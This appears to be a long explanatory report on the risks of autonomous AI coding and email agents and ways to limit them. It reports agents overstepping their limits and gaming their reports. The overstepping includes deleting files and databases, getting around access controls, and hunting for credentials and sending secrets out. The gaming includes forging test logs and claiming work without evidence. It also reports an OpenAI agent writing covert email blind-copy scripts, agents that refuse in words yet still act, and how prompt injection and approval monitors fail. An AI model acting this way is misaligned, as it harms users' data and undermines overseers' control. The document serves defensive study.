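The script also deleted most of the hidden folder inside the project where Git stores earlier versions of the files. Git could still list 7,221 file paths but could not restore their contents. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) notes that a local Git repository is not an independent backup, because one command can destroy both the files and their history. The developer had no remote copy, so the loss was probably permanent. Reddit users suggested recovery software and Windows snapshots, but DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* found no firm information on how many files were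 recovered.

A single wrong character can have a similar effect. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a clean-up command that Claude wrote to delete three project folders, with the symbol for the user's home directory added at the end. Within seconds, the command deleted the developer's documents, photos and years of project files, along with the saved passwords Claude Code needed to connect to its servers. Docker sells container software, which is one of the remedies for this kind of accident.

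### What 547 reported failures have in common

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, looked for patterns across many incidents of harm during normal use, excluding attacks. They collected 16,586 GitHub issues, which are public reports that users file about software, from the pages of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which reports looked relevant, cutting the list to 789. Human reviewers then removed set-up errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs, and confirmed 547 safety failures.

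| Kind of failure | Reports | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or constraint | 221 | 40% |
| Destroyed data, code or system files | 134 | 24% |
| Got around access controls | 100 | 18% |
| Lost track of earlier instructions or the state of the project | 89 | 16% |
| Claimed work without evidence of having done it | 86 | 16% |
| Forged evidence, such as a test log | 53 | 10% |
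| Presented unsafe or unchecked work as sound | 50 | 9% |
| Exposed secrets or other sensitive data | 44 | 8% |

These are the largest of 33 categories, and one report can fall into several. The reviewers rated 150 failures as critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm, and another 176 as high, meaning severe harm that people could repair with a lot of manual work. Together these make up 60% of the sample. Users lost data in 170 cases and money in 48. In one case, an agent chose an enterprise-grade database for 35 megabytes of data, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. In another, an agent hit an authorisation error, searched the developer's computer for credentials and sent the secrets it found to an outside service. PocketOS's agent reacted to its credential problem in much the same way.

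People who file complaints have usually had something go wrong, so the sample can't show how often agents fail. While 60% of the reported failures were serious, the proportion of runs that end in serious failure must be far lower. Claude Code is heavily represented because it is popular and has a busy issue page. Incidents that companies resolve privately don't appear. The reports run only to January 2026 and often omit the model's version, so newer models may fail in different proportions.

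Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge these limits, but they also argue that the risk of catastrophe rises with an agent's freedom to change things. As part of their evidence, they cite that over 65% of the failures occurred during bug fixing or configuration. That figure can't establish a higher risk, because agents are often used to fix bugs. Anthropic classed a third of Claude Code sessions in October 2025 as fixing broken code, so bug fixing would account for many of the failures even if it were no riskier than other work. A simpler reason to accept their conclusion is that an agent that can only read files cannot delete them.

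The 100 cases of agents getting around access controls are more useful for deciding how to set limits. One agent left its assigned folder and changed files in a separate project. A limit is much stronger when the operating system or the remote service enforces it than when the agent is only told to respect it.

### Setting up access before the run

The agent should start with its own account on the computer and on each service it uses. Under the developer's account, it can read everything the developer can, including saved passwords and old tokens. A separate account would have confined the home-directory deletion to the agent's own files. It would also have hidden PocketOS's token if the file containing it was outside the folders the agent could read. Separate accounts also let the logs show which actions were the agent's. But somebody has to set the accounts up, and the agent will sometimes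 stop because it lacks a program or file that the developer has.

That account's credentials should cover only the present task and expire soon after it. Expiry removes the danger of forgotten tokens from past jobs but does little against misuse of a valid one, since nine seconds is shorter than any practical lifetime. Railway offers a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens, leaves none on the user's disk and lets the user choose which projects the agent may manage. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent can't "go rogue" there because it has only predefined tools is too strong. Narrow credentials take time to create and are hard to get right the first time. If one expires or lacks a permission during an overnight run, the run waits until somebody wakes up, which tempts people to grant more access than the task needs.

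If an agent works on a copy of the data, its mistakes affect only the copy. The copy must have no links back to the original, as the developer with the 614 junctions discovered. Copies also take up storage, go out of date and put personal information in more places. A company can replace real names and addresses with invented ones, but this may remove the unusual entry that caused the bug. An agent that works well on a copy may still fail on the original. According to TechRadar, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, tried an email agent on a small test inbox, where it worked as intended. On her real inbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails.

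The agent's environment should also have no route to production. If the network blocks the connection, the agent can't use a production password it finds by accident. At PocketOS, the same Railway API controlled staging and production, so blocking it would have cut the agent off from both. Separate accounts for the two would have solved the problem. The main drawback of blocking production is that the agent can't investigate faults on live systems, as Claude did with Anthropic's crashing training jobs. Read-only access to logs is a reasonable compromise if the logs contain no secrets, and finished changes can go live through the company's normal release procedure.

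Backups limit the damage when the other measures fail, provided that no credential within the agent's reach can delete them. They therefore belong under another account, preferably with another provider. They must also be kept for longer than it takes to notice an error. In February 2026, Railway's *Backups* page listed daily backups kept for 6 days, weekly ones kept for 27 and monthly ones kept for 89. A customer with only daily backups who notices a corrupted table after a week has no clean version left. Backups require storage, and someone has to restore one occasionally to check that they work. Copies that nobody can quickly delete also make it harder to erase a customer's personal data on request.

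Finally, a destructive step should have a dry run, which lists what a command would affect without carrying it out. If the September clean-up script had first listed the files it was about to delete, following the junctions as the real deletion did, the list would have had 55,550 entries instead of 7,332. Software can check the list and stop the deletion if the count is too high or a file lies outside the intended folder. For files, this usually takes a few minutes at most. But some commands have no dry run, and the data may change between the dry run and the actual run.

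Some tools also require a person's consent. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* describes a version of its database software that blocks the most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a person approves them. Prisma, which is promoting a newer version, considers this insufficient. The check works only if the software detects the agent, and an agent may also reach the database another way, just as PocketOS's agent used the API and so avoided the dashboard's 48-hour delay. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email, but an agent can type a name too, so only approval through a channel it can't use would meet his requirement.

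The effort is easiest to justify for work that companies give agents repeatedly. In the earlier example of converting the shop's old orders, a 5% chance of an unnoticed $10,000 error added $500 to the expected cost of each run. If good backups made it possible to repair that error for $500, the expected loss would fall to $25, saving $475 per run. An $800 set-up would then pay for itself by the second run.

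### Laptop, container or virtual machine

A sandbox is an environment built to keep an agent's actions from reaching anything outside it. Developers mostly choose a container, a virtual machine or no sandbox.

| Where the agent runs | What protects the rest of the computer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on a laptop | The permissions of the agent's account | No extra set-up |
| In a container | A separate view of files and programs, on a shared operating-system core | Starts in seconds, but someone must choose which folders to share |
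| In a separate virtual machine | A complete operating system of its own, on simulated hardware | More memory, a slower start and another system to maintain |

An agent in a container can reach only the folders that its user shares with the container. If the developer in the September case had shared only the test copy, the agent could not have reached any other folders through the junctions. Sharing the whole home directory for convenience removes most of this protection. An agent could also escape through a flaw in the operating-system core that all containers on the machine share, or through a setting that gives the container control over the software managing it.

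Virtual machines are harder to escape than containers. They are also easy to reset, because the user can save a snapshot before the run and return to it afterwards. A container is usually enough for an hour of editing familiar code. A virtual machine, ideally on a computer that holds nothing else of value, is better for an agent that will run overnight, install unfamiliar software and read material from strangers.

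Neither would have protected PocketOS if the token had been inside the sandbox with the agent. The request went over the internet with a valid token, and Railway would have treated it the same way wherever it came from. A sandbox must therefore also limit which secrets enter it and which outside addresses the agent can contact. Firewalls usually filter by numeric address, but websites share and change these addresses, so allowing only certain sites usually requires a proxy, a program that checks each request before passing it on. The agent then can't fetch a library or read documentation from an unlisted site, and someone has to keep the list up to date.

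### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

Outsiders can also try to steer an agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions for the agent to follow in material it reads, such as a web page, a code comment or a bug report. This can work because the user's request and everything the agent reads reach the model as text in the same context window. Developers train models to give priority to the user, but this learned tendency can fail, and nothing in the text strictly separates instructions from information. In a chat, the result is usually a strange answer that a person can ignore, but an agent may act on the planted text before anybody sees it.

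Exposure grows with the length of the run. If a fraction p of pages carries an instruction that the agent would follow, and it reads n pages, then:

chance of meeting at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one page in 1,000 carries a planted instruction, an agent that reads 50 pages has a 5% chance of meeting at least one. The chance rises to 39% at 500 pages and 86% at 2,000. The rate of one in 1,000 is illustrative, and the calculation treats pages as independent. If planted text clusters on a few websites, most runs would meet none and a few would meet several.

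A model that is ten times harder to fool would cut the risk over 500 pages from 39% to 5%, but a run ten times as long would bring it back to 39%. With the original model, splitting the 500 pages among ten separate runs leaves the overall risk at 39% but reduces the possible damage, because each run ends sooner and can be given only the credentials for its own part.

An agent that follows a planted instruction can do only what its access allows. To leak a secret, for example, it needs both the secret and a way to send it out. A user can therefore have one run read the web without credentials, then give its summary to a second run that has credentials but no web access. This takes longer, the second run can't look anything up, and the summary may repeat the planted text.

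There is much less evidence about real attacks on coding agents than about accidents. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Amazon narrowly avoided distributing unsafe code through a compromised release of its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. The danger was in the assistant's own software, so avoiding suspicious web pages would not have protected its users, but a restricted account might have. They also cite experiments with a test suite called RedCode, in which agents frequently complied with attacks phrased in natural language. Such experiments can't measure how often people attempt these attacks outside the laboratory.

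The study's 547 reports can't provide that figure either, because they cover ordinary use. Some such reports may result from attacks, since a user whose agent obeyed planted text might see only an unexplained deletion and report it as a mistake.

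## Keeping instructions and progress intact

Even without an attacker, an agent can stray from its user's instructions if they drop out of the text the model receives. A language model keeps no memory between actions, so the harness resends the whole record of the run before each one. On a long run, this record eventually outgrows the context window, and the harness has to leave something out.

Chat users can reach the same limit, but they read every answer and can repeat whatever the assistant has forgotten. An agent may take a hundred more actions before anyone notices that it has forgotten something.

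### When the context window fills

Harnesses measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a context window holds 200,000 tokens and each action adds 1,500, mostly from files and test reports. The window fills after about 130 actions. If compaction replaces everything in it with a 10,000-token summary, nearly 130 more actions fit before the next compaction, so a run of 1,000 actions needs about seven compactions.

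Each compaction can lose an instruction, and the risk compounds like errors in a chain of actions. Suppose, for illustration, that each summary keeps an instruction 95% of the time and nothing restores it if it is lost. The instruction then has about a 70% chance of surviving seven compactions, or 93% if each summary keeps it 99% of the time. A harness can avoid the problem by copying the user's original request word for word into every new context. The copy takes up a little of the context window, and it doesn't include limits the user added later unless the harness stores those too.

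Compaction is only one way to carry work forward, and many harnesses combine several:

| Method | What the agent keeps | What it can lose | How the loss shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | The goal, the main results and the next step | Exact wording, limits on the task, reasons for rejecting an approach | It repeats a failed attempt or does something the user ruled out |
| Notes in files | Whatever it wrote down, word for word | Anything it did not write down, or learned later without correcting the note | It acts on an outdated statement |
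| Fresh sessions that read the notes | The notes and the saved files | Everything that was only in the earlier conversation | It spends its first actions rediscovering the project, or redoes finished work |
| Helper agents with their own contexts | Each helper's final report | The evidence behind the report; the helper may also never see the full request | A helper answers the wrong question, or two helpers do the same work |

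One advantage of a fresh session over a long conversation is that it starts without a record of earlier mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when the record already contains some.

An agent's progress notes can still contain errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 steps reporting that it was waiting for a reply. If it had written "asked Alex, awaiting reply" in a progress note, a fresh session would have started with the same error.

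Helper agents save space in the main context, since a helper can search fifty files and return one paragraph, but they also make faults harder to trace. In Claude Research, Anthropic's research assistant, a lead agent sends several helpers to search in parallel and then combines their findings. According to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), users complained that the assistant missed readily available information, and Anthropic's team could not tell whether the cause was poor search terms, a bad choice of sources or a broken tool. The team found the causes only after it began recording what each agent did.

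### A summary that leaves out one sentence

The developer at the online shop asks an agent to convert the orders from 2019 to 2023 to the new format. She tells it to work in a folder of copies and adds, "Do not touch the originals." After 130 actions the context window is full, and the model writes this summary:

> The goal is to convert the orders from 2019 to 2023 to the new format. The orders from 2019 to 2021 are done, and all tests pass. The disk is nearly full, so the next step is to free some space and then convert 2022 and 2023.

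Everything in the summary is true, and a person skimming it would find nothing wrong. But the agent is now short of disk space and has a large folder of old files that it has already converted, so deleting the originals for 2019 to 2021 looks like a sensible way to free some space. Someone watching the agent would first notice that a sentence was missing from the summary when a command named the originals' folder, and otherwise the first sign would be finding the folder empty.

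Summaries are probably prone to this kind of omission because they mostly describe what happened, and obeying a prohibition leaves no event to describe. The developer's sentence appeared only once, at the start, because the agent had followed it. A persistent test failure, by contrast, can fill much of the record.

The developer could have the harness require every summary to list the user's limits under a separate heading, copied word for word. She could also make the originals read-only, so that the agent would get an error message if it tried to delete them.

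### A harness for work that takes many sessions

Some jobs are too long for even a well-summarised conversation. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes a harness for such work that he built at Anthropic, where he is a researcher. Ordinary Claude Code eventually stops and waits for its user, so Carlini put it in a loop that starts a new session whenever the last one ends:

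1. The loop starts a session in a fresh container and gives it the same prompt every time. The prompt describes the problem and asks the agent to break it into small pieces, keep track of its work, choose what to do next and continue until the result is perfect.
2. The agent reads the project's guides and progress files, since it has no other knowledge of earlier sessions.
3. It claims one task by writing a small text file, called a lock, to a shared folder.
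4. It does the work, runs the tests and keeps the progress files up to date. For a difficult bug, these often include a list of failed approaches.
5. It fetches the other agents' latest changes, merges them with its own, uploads the result to the shared repository and removes its lock.

The upload serves as a checkpoint. If a later session damages the code, Git can restore the earlier version, and a session that fails halfway loses only its work on one task.

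Carlini also adapted the tests to the model's weaknesses. A test program that prints thousands of lines fills the context window with useless text, so his printed a few lines and wrote the details to a log file. The log put each error and its cause on one line so that a simple search would find them. Claude has no sense of time and, left alone, would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell whether it had broken something, but different agents had different samples. With 10% samples, 16 agents would together cover about 81% of the tests.

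The loop had no stopping rule. It ended once, by accident, when Claude ran a command that killed every process of a certain type, including the loop.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Carlini used this harness in February 2026 to find out how much a team of agents could build with little supervision. He asked the agents for a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions for a processor. He wanted it written from scratch in the programming language Rust and able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. He specified parts of the design but left the details to the agents.

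Over two weeks, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000 in total. The compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Opus 4.5 had also produced a compiler that passed large test suites, but it could not compile any real large project.

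The agents wrote a total of 140 million tokens. The finished compiler makes up less than 1% of that, assuming roughly ten tokens per line. The rest would have been code the agents later replaced, along with their reasoning, commands and notes.

With no agent in charge, each usually picked what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to compile it.

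The Linux kernel was harder to divide among agents because compiling it is one giant task. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents achieved little more than one. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled with Claude's compiler. If it failed, the harness recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again. Halving the number of possible files each time would find a single faulty file among 1,000 in about ten builds. Different agents could now work on bugs in different files, although some files failed only in combination with another and needed a further search.

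Carlini gave some agents specialized jobs. One merged duplicate code, because language models often reimplement existing functions. Others worked on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of the code it produced, its overall design and its documentation.

Towards the end, the agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini added an automatic pipeline that tested each change and enforced stricter rules on what agents could add. He then tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining faults, but new features and fixes still often broke what already worked, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus's abilities.

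Linux on x86 starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code Claude's compiler produced for this stage was over 60 kilobytes, above the limit of 32. The compiler therefore calls GCC for that part and builds Linux entirely by itself only for ARM and RISC-V. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. Some projects would not compile. Even with every optimisation on, the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with none. Carlini considered the Rust code reasonable but far below an expert's.

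The $20,000 also excludes Carlini's own time. He spent most of his effort on the agents' environment, finding test suites, writing checking programs and build scripts, watching for mistakes and designing new tests to catch them. He doesn't say how many hours this took, but he says the project cost a fraction of what he would have needed to write the compiler himself, which is easy to believe because the compiler is 100,000 lines long.

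This method suits a compiler unusually well because a compiler's expected behaviour is well documented, public test suites already exist, and when the right output is unclear, it can usually be checked against an established compiler. The online shop has no second, trusted version of its software to compare with. For most companies, writing tests good enough to guide 2,000 sessions would be a much larger part of the work than it is for a compiler.

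### Forgotten constraints

A lost constraint is harder to test for than a broken compiler, and there is little public evidence on how often constraints are lost. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. OpenAI trained a model specifically to remember them, and that model kept to acceptable behaviour for longer. The company gives no figures. After pausing internal use of a long-running model, it introduced this training together with new tests and monitoring, so outsiders cannot tell how much the training contributed. OpenAI also doesn't explain whether the instructions had disappeared from the context or were still there but had less effect, and copying them into each new context would fix the first problem but not the second.

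Summer Yue's email agent seems to have lost an instruction in February 2026, when it kept deleting messages even though she told it to stop. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that her real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction", during which the agent "lost my original instruction". That would explain why the agent had behaved well on her small test inbox, which probably never triggered compaction.

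Yue was less sure why the agent had become so eager to act. When someone suggested that she had told it elsewhere to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted every such instruction she could find in the agent's text files, but might have missed one. If so, compaction could have removed her limit, which was in the conversation, and left the instruction to be proactive, which was in a file. Compaction alone also doesn't explain why her commands to stop had no effect, since she presumably sent them afterwards. The harness may have held them until the agent finished its turn, or the model may have received them and carried on.

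An agent can also abandon its task when the summary is correct. *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a case from 17 October that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An internal research model in a training run had been given the task of writing a document about health and fitness priorities. After compaction, the summary still described that task accurately, but the agent began looking for a script about vehicle costs, which nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find one, it assumed that a colleague had rebuilt the environment, and it wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address.

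An OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly blind-copy email to a recipient it called an "attacker" in its reasoning. *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie* (Schock, 2026) reports that the agent continued even after it had seen its real task. It never ran the scripts, and no email went out. OpenAI's automated monitoring found the case.

OpenAI is unsure of the cause. Hindustan Times quotes its report as saying that the behaviour "might be rooted in interventions involved in training models to resist prompt injections". This would fit the agent's use of the word "attacker", because such training may include many situations in which an attacker wants a secret copy of something. An agent that lost track of its task after a reset might then have continued one of those situations. This is only a guess about a single case, but it gives users a reason to check more than the summary.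 An agent's first few actions after a compaction should relate to its task, and an unrelated one, such as a search for vehicle costs in a fitness project, is easy to spot.

In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) studied agents that violated a constraint they had stated themselves a few steps earlier. They gave seven models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and set four tasks with a limit of ten steps each. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six models refused in words, but four of them, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, still used their tools. One agent called the request unethical and illegal, then repeatedly read the database file and tried to run code that would delete the record.

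The runs were too short for compaction to be a likely cause. Yu and colleagues argue that the refusal was only text, and that nothing in the harness made it stop the run. The harness therefore kept prompting the model for a next step, with the user's request still in the context. They propose a separate program that compares each action with what the agent has declared and can end the run. When they replayed the recorded failures, the program flagged every unsafe action in time. But it used the detection rules that the researchers had written to score those runs, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on new ones.

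The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in its description as a pilot. Each model attempted each task only once in each of two set-ups, and most of the models date from 2024. The scoring was also strict, because any use of a tool on a harmful request counted as a failure. An agent that only opened the file scored the same as one that tried to delete the record. The results are good evidence that an agent that refuses in words may still act, but weak evidence about runs that last for hours.

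### Where errors enter a long run

Wang and colleagues looked for where the error began in 95 failed runs from two public collections of work by teams of agents. A Claude model read each run in full and filled in 38 fields, including where the error began, how it spread and whether anything in the run contradicted it.

Errors usually started early. In the larger collection, which supplied 88 of the runs, the typical error occurred 18% of the way through and showed only much later. People had already labelled the decisive mistake in these runs. Claude's answer was within one step of theirs in 52 runs. In 37, Claude chose an earlier step than they had, usually because the plan already contained a wrong assumption. Wang and colleagues also cite an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs, which likewise found that errors started early and showed late.

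In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. When agents responded to a problem, they usually changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, and no response fully removed an error.

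Restoring a saved checkpoint can fix only some failures. Claude judged that returning the agent to the point just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have made the same mistake. Before restarting a failed run from its notes, a user should therefore check both the notes and the original brief.

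Helper agents sometimes had the wrong task from the start. In one system, a managing agent assembled a team of specialists for each question, and in about a fifth of the failed runs it gave the team a garbled or different question. Sending each helper the user's exact words along with its own assignment would guard against this, though it would make the messages somewhat longer.

The harness was at fault in other runs. Wang and colleagues searched the text of 58 runs by another system, Magentic-One. In 25 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent, and the harness had then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed some other agent for 21 of these failures. This finding comes from a text search, so it doesn't depend on Claude's reading of the runs. A harness should report that the run crashed instead of printing an answer.

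The other figures are less certain. Wang and colleagues didn't have people check Claude's records for consistency, and they didn't test whether any remedy would have prevented a failure. They also didn't study successful runs, which may contain just as many ignored warnings. A reader who knows that a run failed will find the warning signs more easily than an agent could at the time. Most of the runs were also short, with a median of 33 steps in one part of the main collection and nine in the other.

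### Updating the software during a run

Long runs also make it harder to change the software around them. Suppose a company updates its system once a day. If a chat answer takes 30 seconds, about one answer in 2,900 will be in progress during an update, and the user can ask again. If runs last six hours and start at all times of day, one in four will be in progress. The update may rename a tool or change the format of the notes, while the agent's context still contains the old description.

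Ge and colleagues report that Anthropic kept the old and new versions of Claude Research running side by side during updates and moved traffic over gradually, so that active runs could continue. The company has to pay for both versions until the last old run ends, which could take days. An urgent security fix can't wait that long, so the operator also needs a way to stop a run and resume it on the new version.

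Carlini's loop ran separate sessions and reread the prompt file at the start of each one, which made updates simpler. A change to the prompt reached each agent as soon as it finished its current task, but the old progress notes still had to make sense under the new instructions.

An agent that is stopped and resumed may repeat actions it has already taken on outside services. Restoring its saved state does not undo a payment, and Wang and colleagues warn that agents restored by current frameworks can make the same payment twice. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching a unique number to each request, so that the receiving service can ignore a repeat. After a restart, however, an agent's model writes the request again, perhaps in slightly different words, so a number calculated from its text may no longer match. The harness can avoid this by assigning the number itself and storing it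 outside the model's context. For refunds at the online shop, it could assign one number to each refund, which the payment service would accept only once.

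## Supervising a run while it is under way

Permissions, backups and good notes guard against mistakes that somebody foresaw. To catch the rest, someone has to notice that a run is going wrong while there is still time to stop it. Chat users do this by reading the answers, but an agent may take a thousand actions in an afternoon, so its user has to choose which ones to check.

The table lists five ways of doing this, roughly from the most human effort to the least. A team can combine them.

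| Way of supervising | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | A command that looks wrong when read alone | Harm that depends on earlier steps, and most things once the person stops reading |
| Approve only listed kinds of action | Dangers that somebody listed, such as any deletion | Unlisted dangers, and harmful commands of a permitted kind |
| Let software approve routine actions | Many destructive commands, at any hour | Cases where the software misjudges what the user agreed to |
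| Watch and interrupt | A wrong approach, or a change that keeps growing | Damage done in seconds |
| Review the whole run at intervals | Steps that are harmful only in combination | Anything irreversible done between reviews |

### Approving every action

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of these requests, while its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high rate proves little by itself.

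In an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, once in each session, replaced a permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Their catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's software reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the commands that auto mode missed, so adding their reviews would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

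Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison, and the testers had no code or data of their own to lose. Someone whose live database is at stake probably reads more carefully. But developers describe similar habits in their own work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't, and a difference remained after allowing for how much they used agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners said they grew less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and skipped review when short of time.

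Prompts also give people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105. Users had switched the prompts off in 80 cases, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine whatever the script contains.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better approval prompts help. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. They approved 32.5% when the prompt included the user's original instructions and a full log of the run, and 24.2% when it arranged the same facts to show what the action would bring about. The difference between those last two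 rates could be due to chance. The median decision took 33 to 39 seconds with the fuller prompts and 16 seconds with the ordinary one. Because half the requests were unsafe, the volunteers had much more reason to stay alert than someone who meets one dangerous command in a thousand.

### Approving only listed kinds of action

A person who has fewer actions to approve should be able to give each one more attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the harness sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. It blocks some outright, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. At the online shop, the agent might be allowed to read files and run tests freely, required to ask before deleting anything, and blocked from issuing refunds.

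The list of permitted actions is the weak point, and it tends to grow. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that many of these rules permitted almost anything. A rule that lets the agent run any Python program, for example, also lets it run one that deletes the order history.

A sandbox can replace a list of approved actions, because the harness can approve any action that stays inside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Skipping those prompts is safe only if the user has set up the sandbox correctly.

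Rules may also fail because the people who write them put off deciding what the agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action, some relied on a software reviewer, and some wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than approving each action did.

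Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually said yes when asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. Perhaps participants felt that they had already screened the actions by writing the rules. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't show why.

People who approved each action in Yan's study also blocked about six percentage points more of the overreach than the software reviewer did, the reverse of Anthropic's result. The gap is small, and the two studies used different software and tasks. Still, the contrast is consistent with the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment, since people may do tolerably well over 18 prompts when trouble is common but badly over hundreds when it is rare.

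### Letting software approve routine actions

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a second model that judges the agent's actions. According to Anthropic, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. The second model checks everything else. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt, and then reasons at length about anything it has flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. This is meant to prevent the agent's justifications, or instructions planted in that material, from influencing the decision.

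In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two checks together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the two checks missed 17%. Because the sample was so small, with about nine misses, the true rate could be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the pull request" does not give an agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

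Withholding the material the agent has read also has a drawback. In the September case of the 48,218 deleted files, the danger came from links on the developer's disk. A reviewer that saw only the clean-up script might have had no way of knowing about them, and a person reading it could easily have missed the problem too.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions.

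*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that commercial agents often offer a software reviewer as the only alternative to repeated prompts, and that users may have little or no control over that reviewer. Claude Code does let users add their own trusted services and blocking rules. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, but it still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

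### Watching and interrupting

Many experienced users have stopped approving each action and step in only when something looks wrong. In Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

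Anthropic takes the two trends together as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder, less favourably, says experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The averages are consistent with both readings, because they don't show whether the people who approve everything are also the ones who interrupt. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of how closely users watch.

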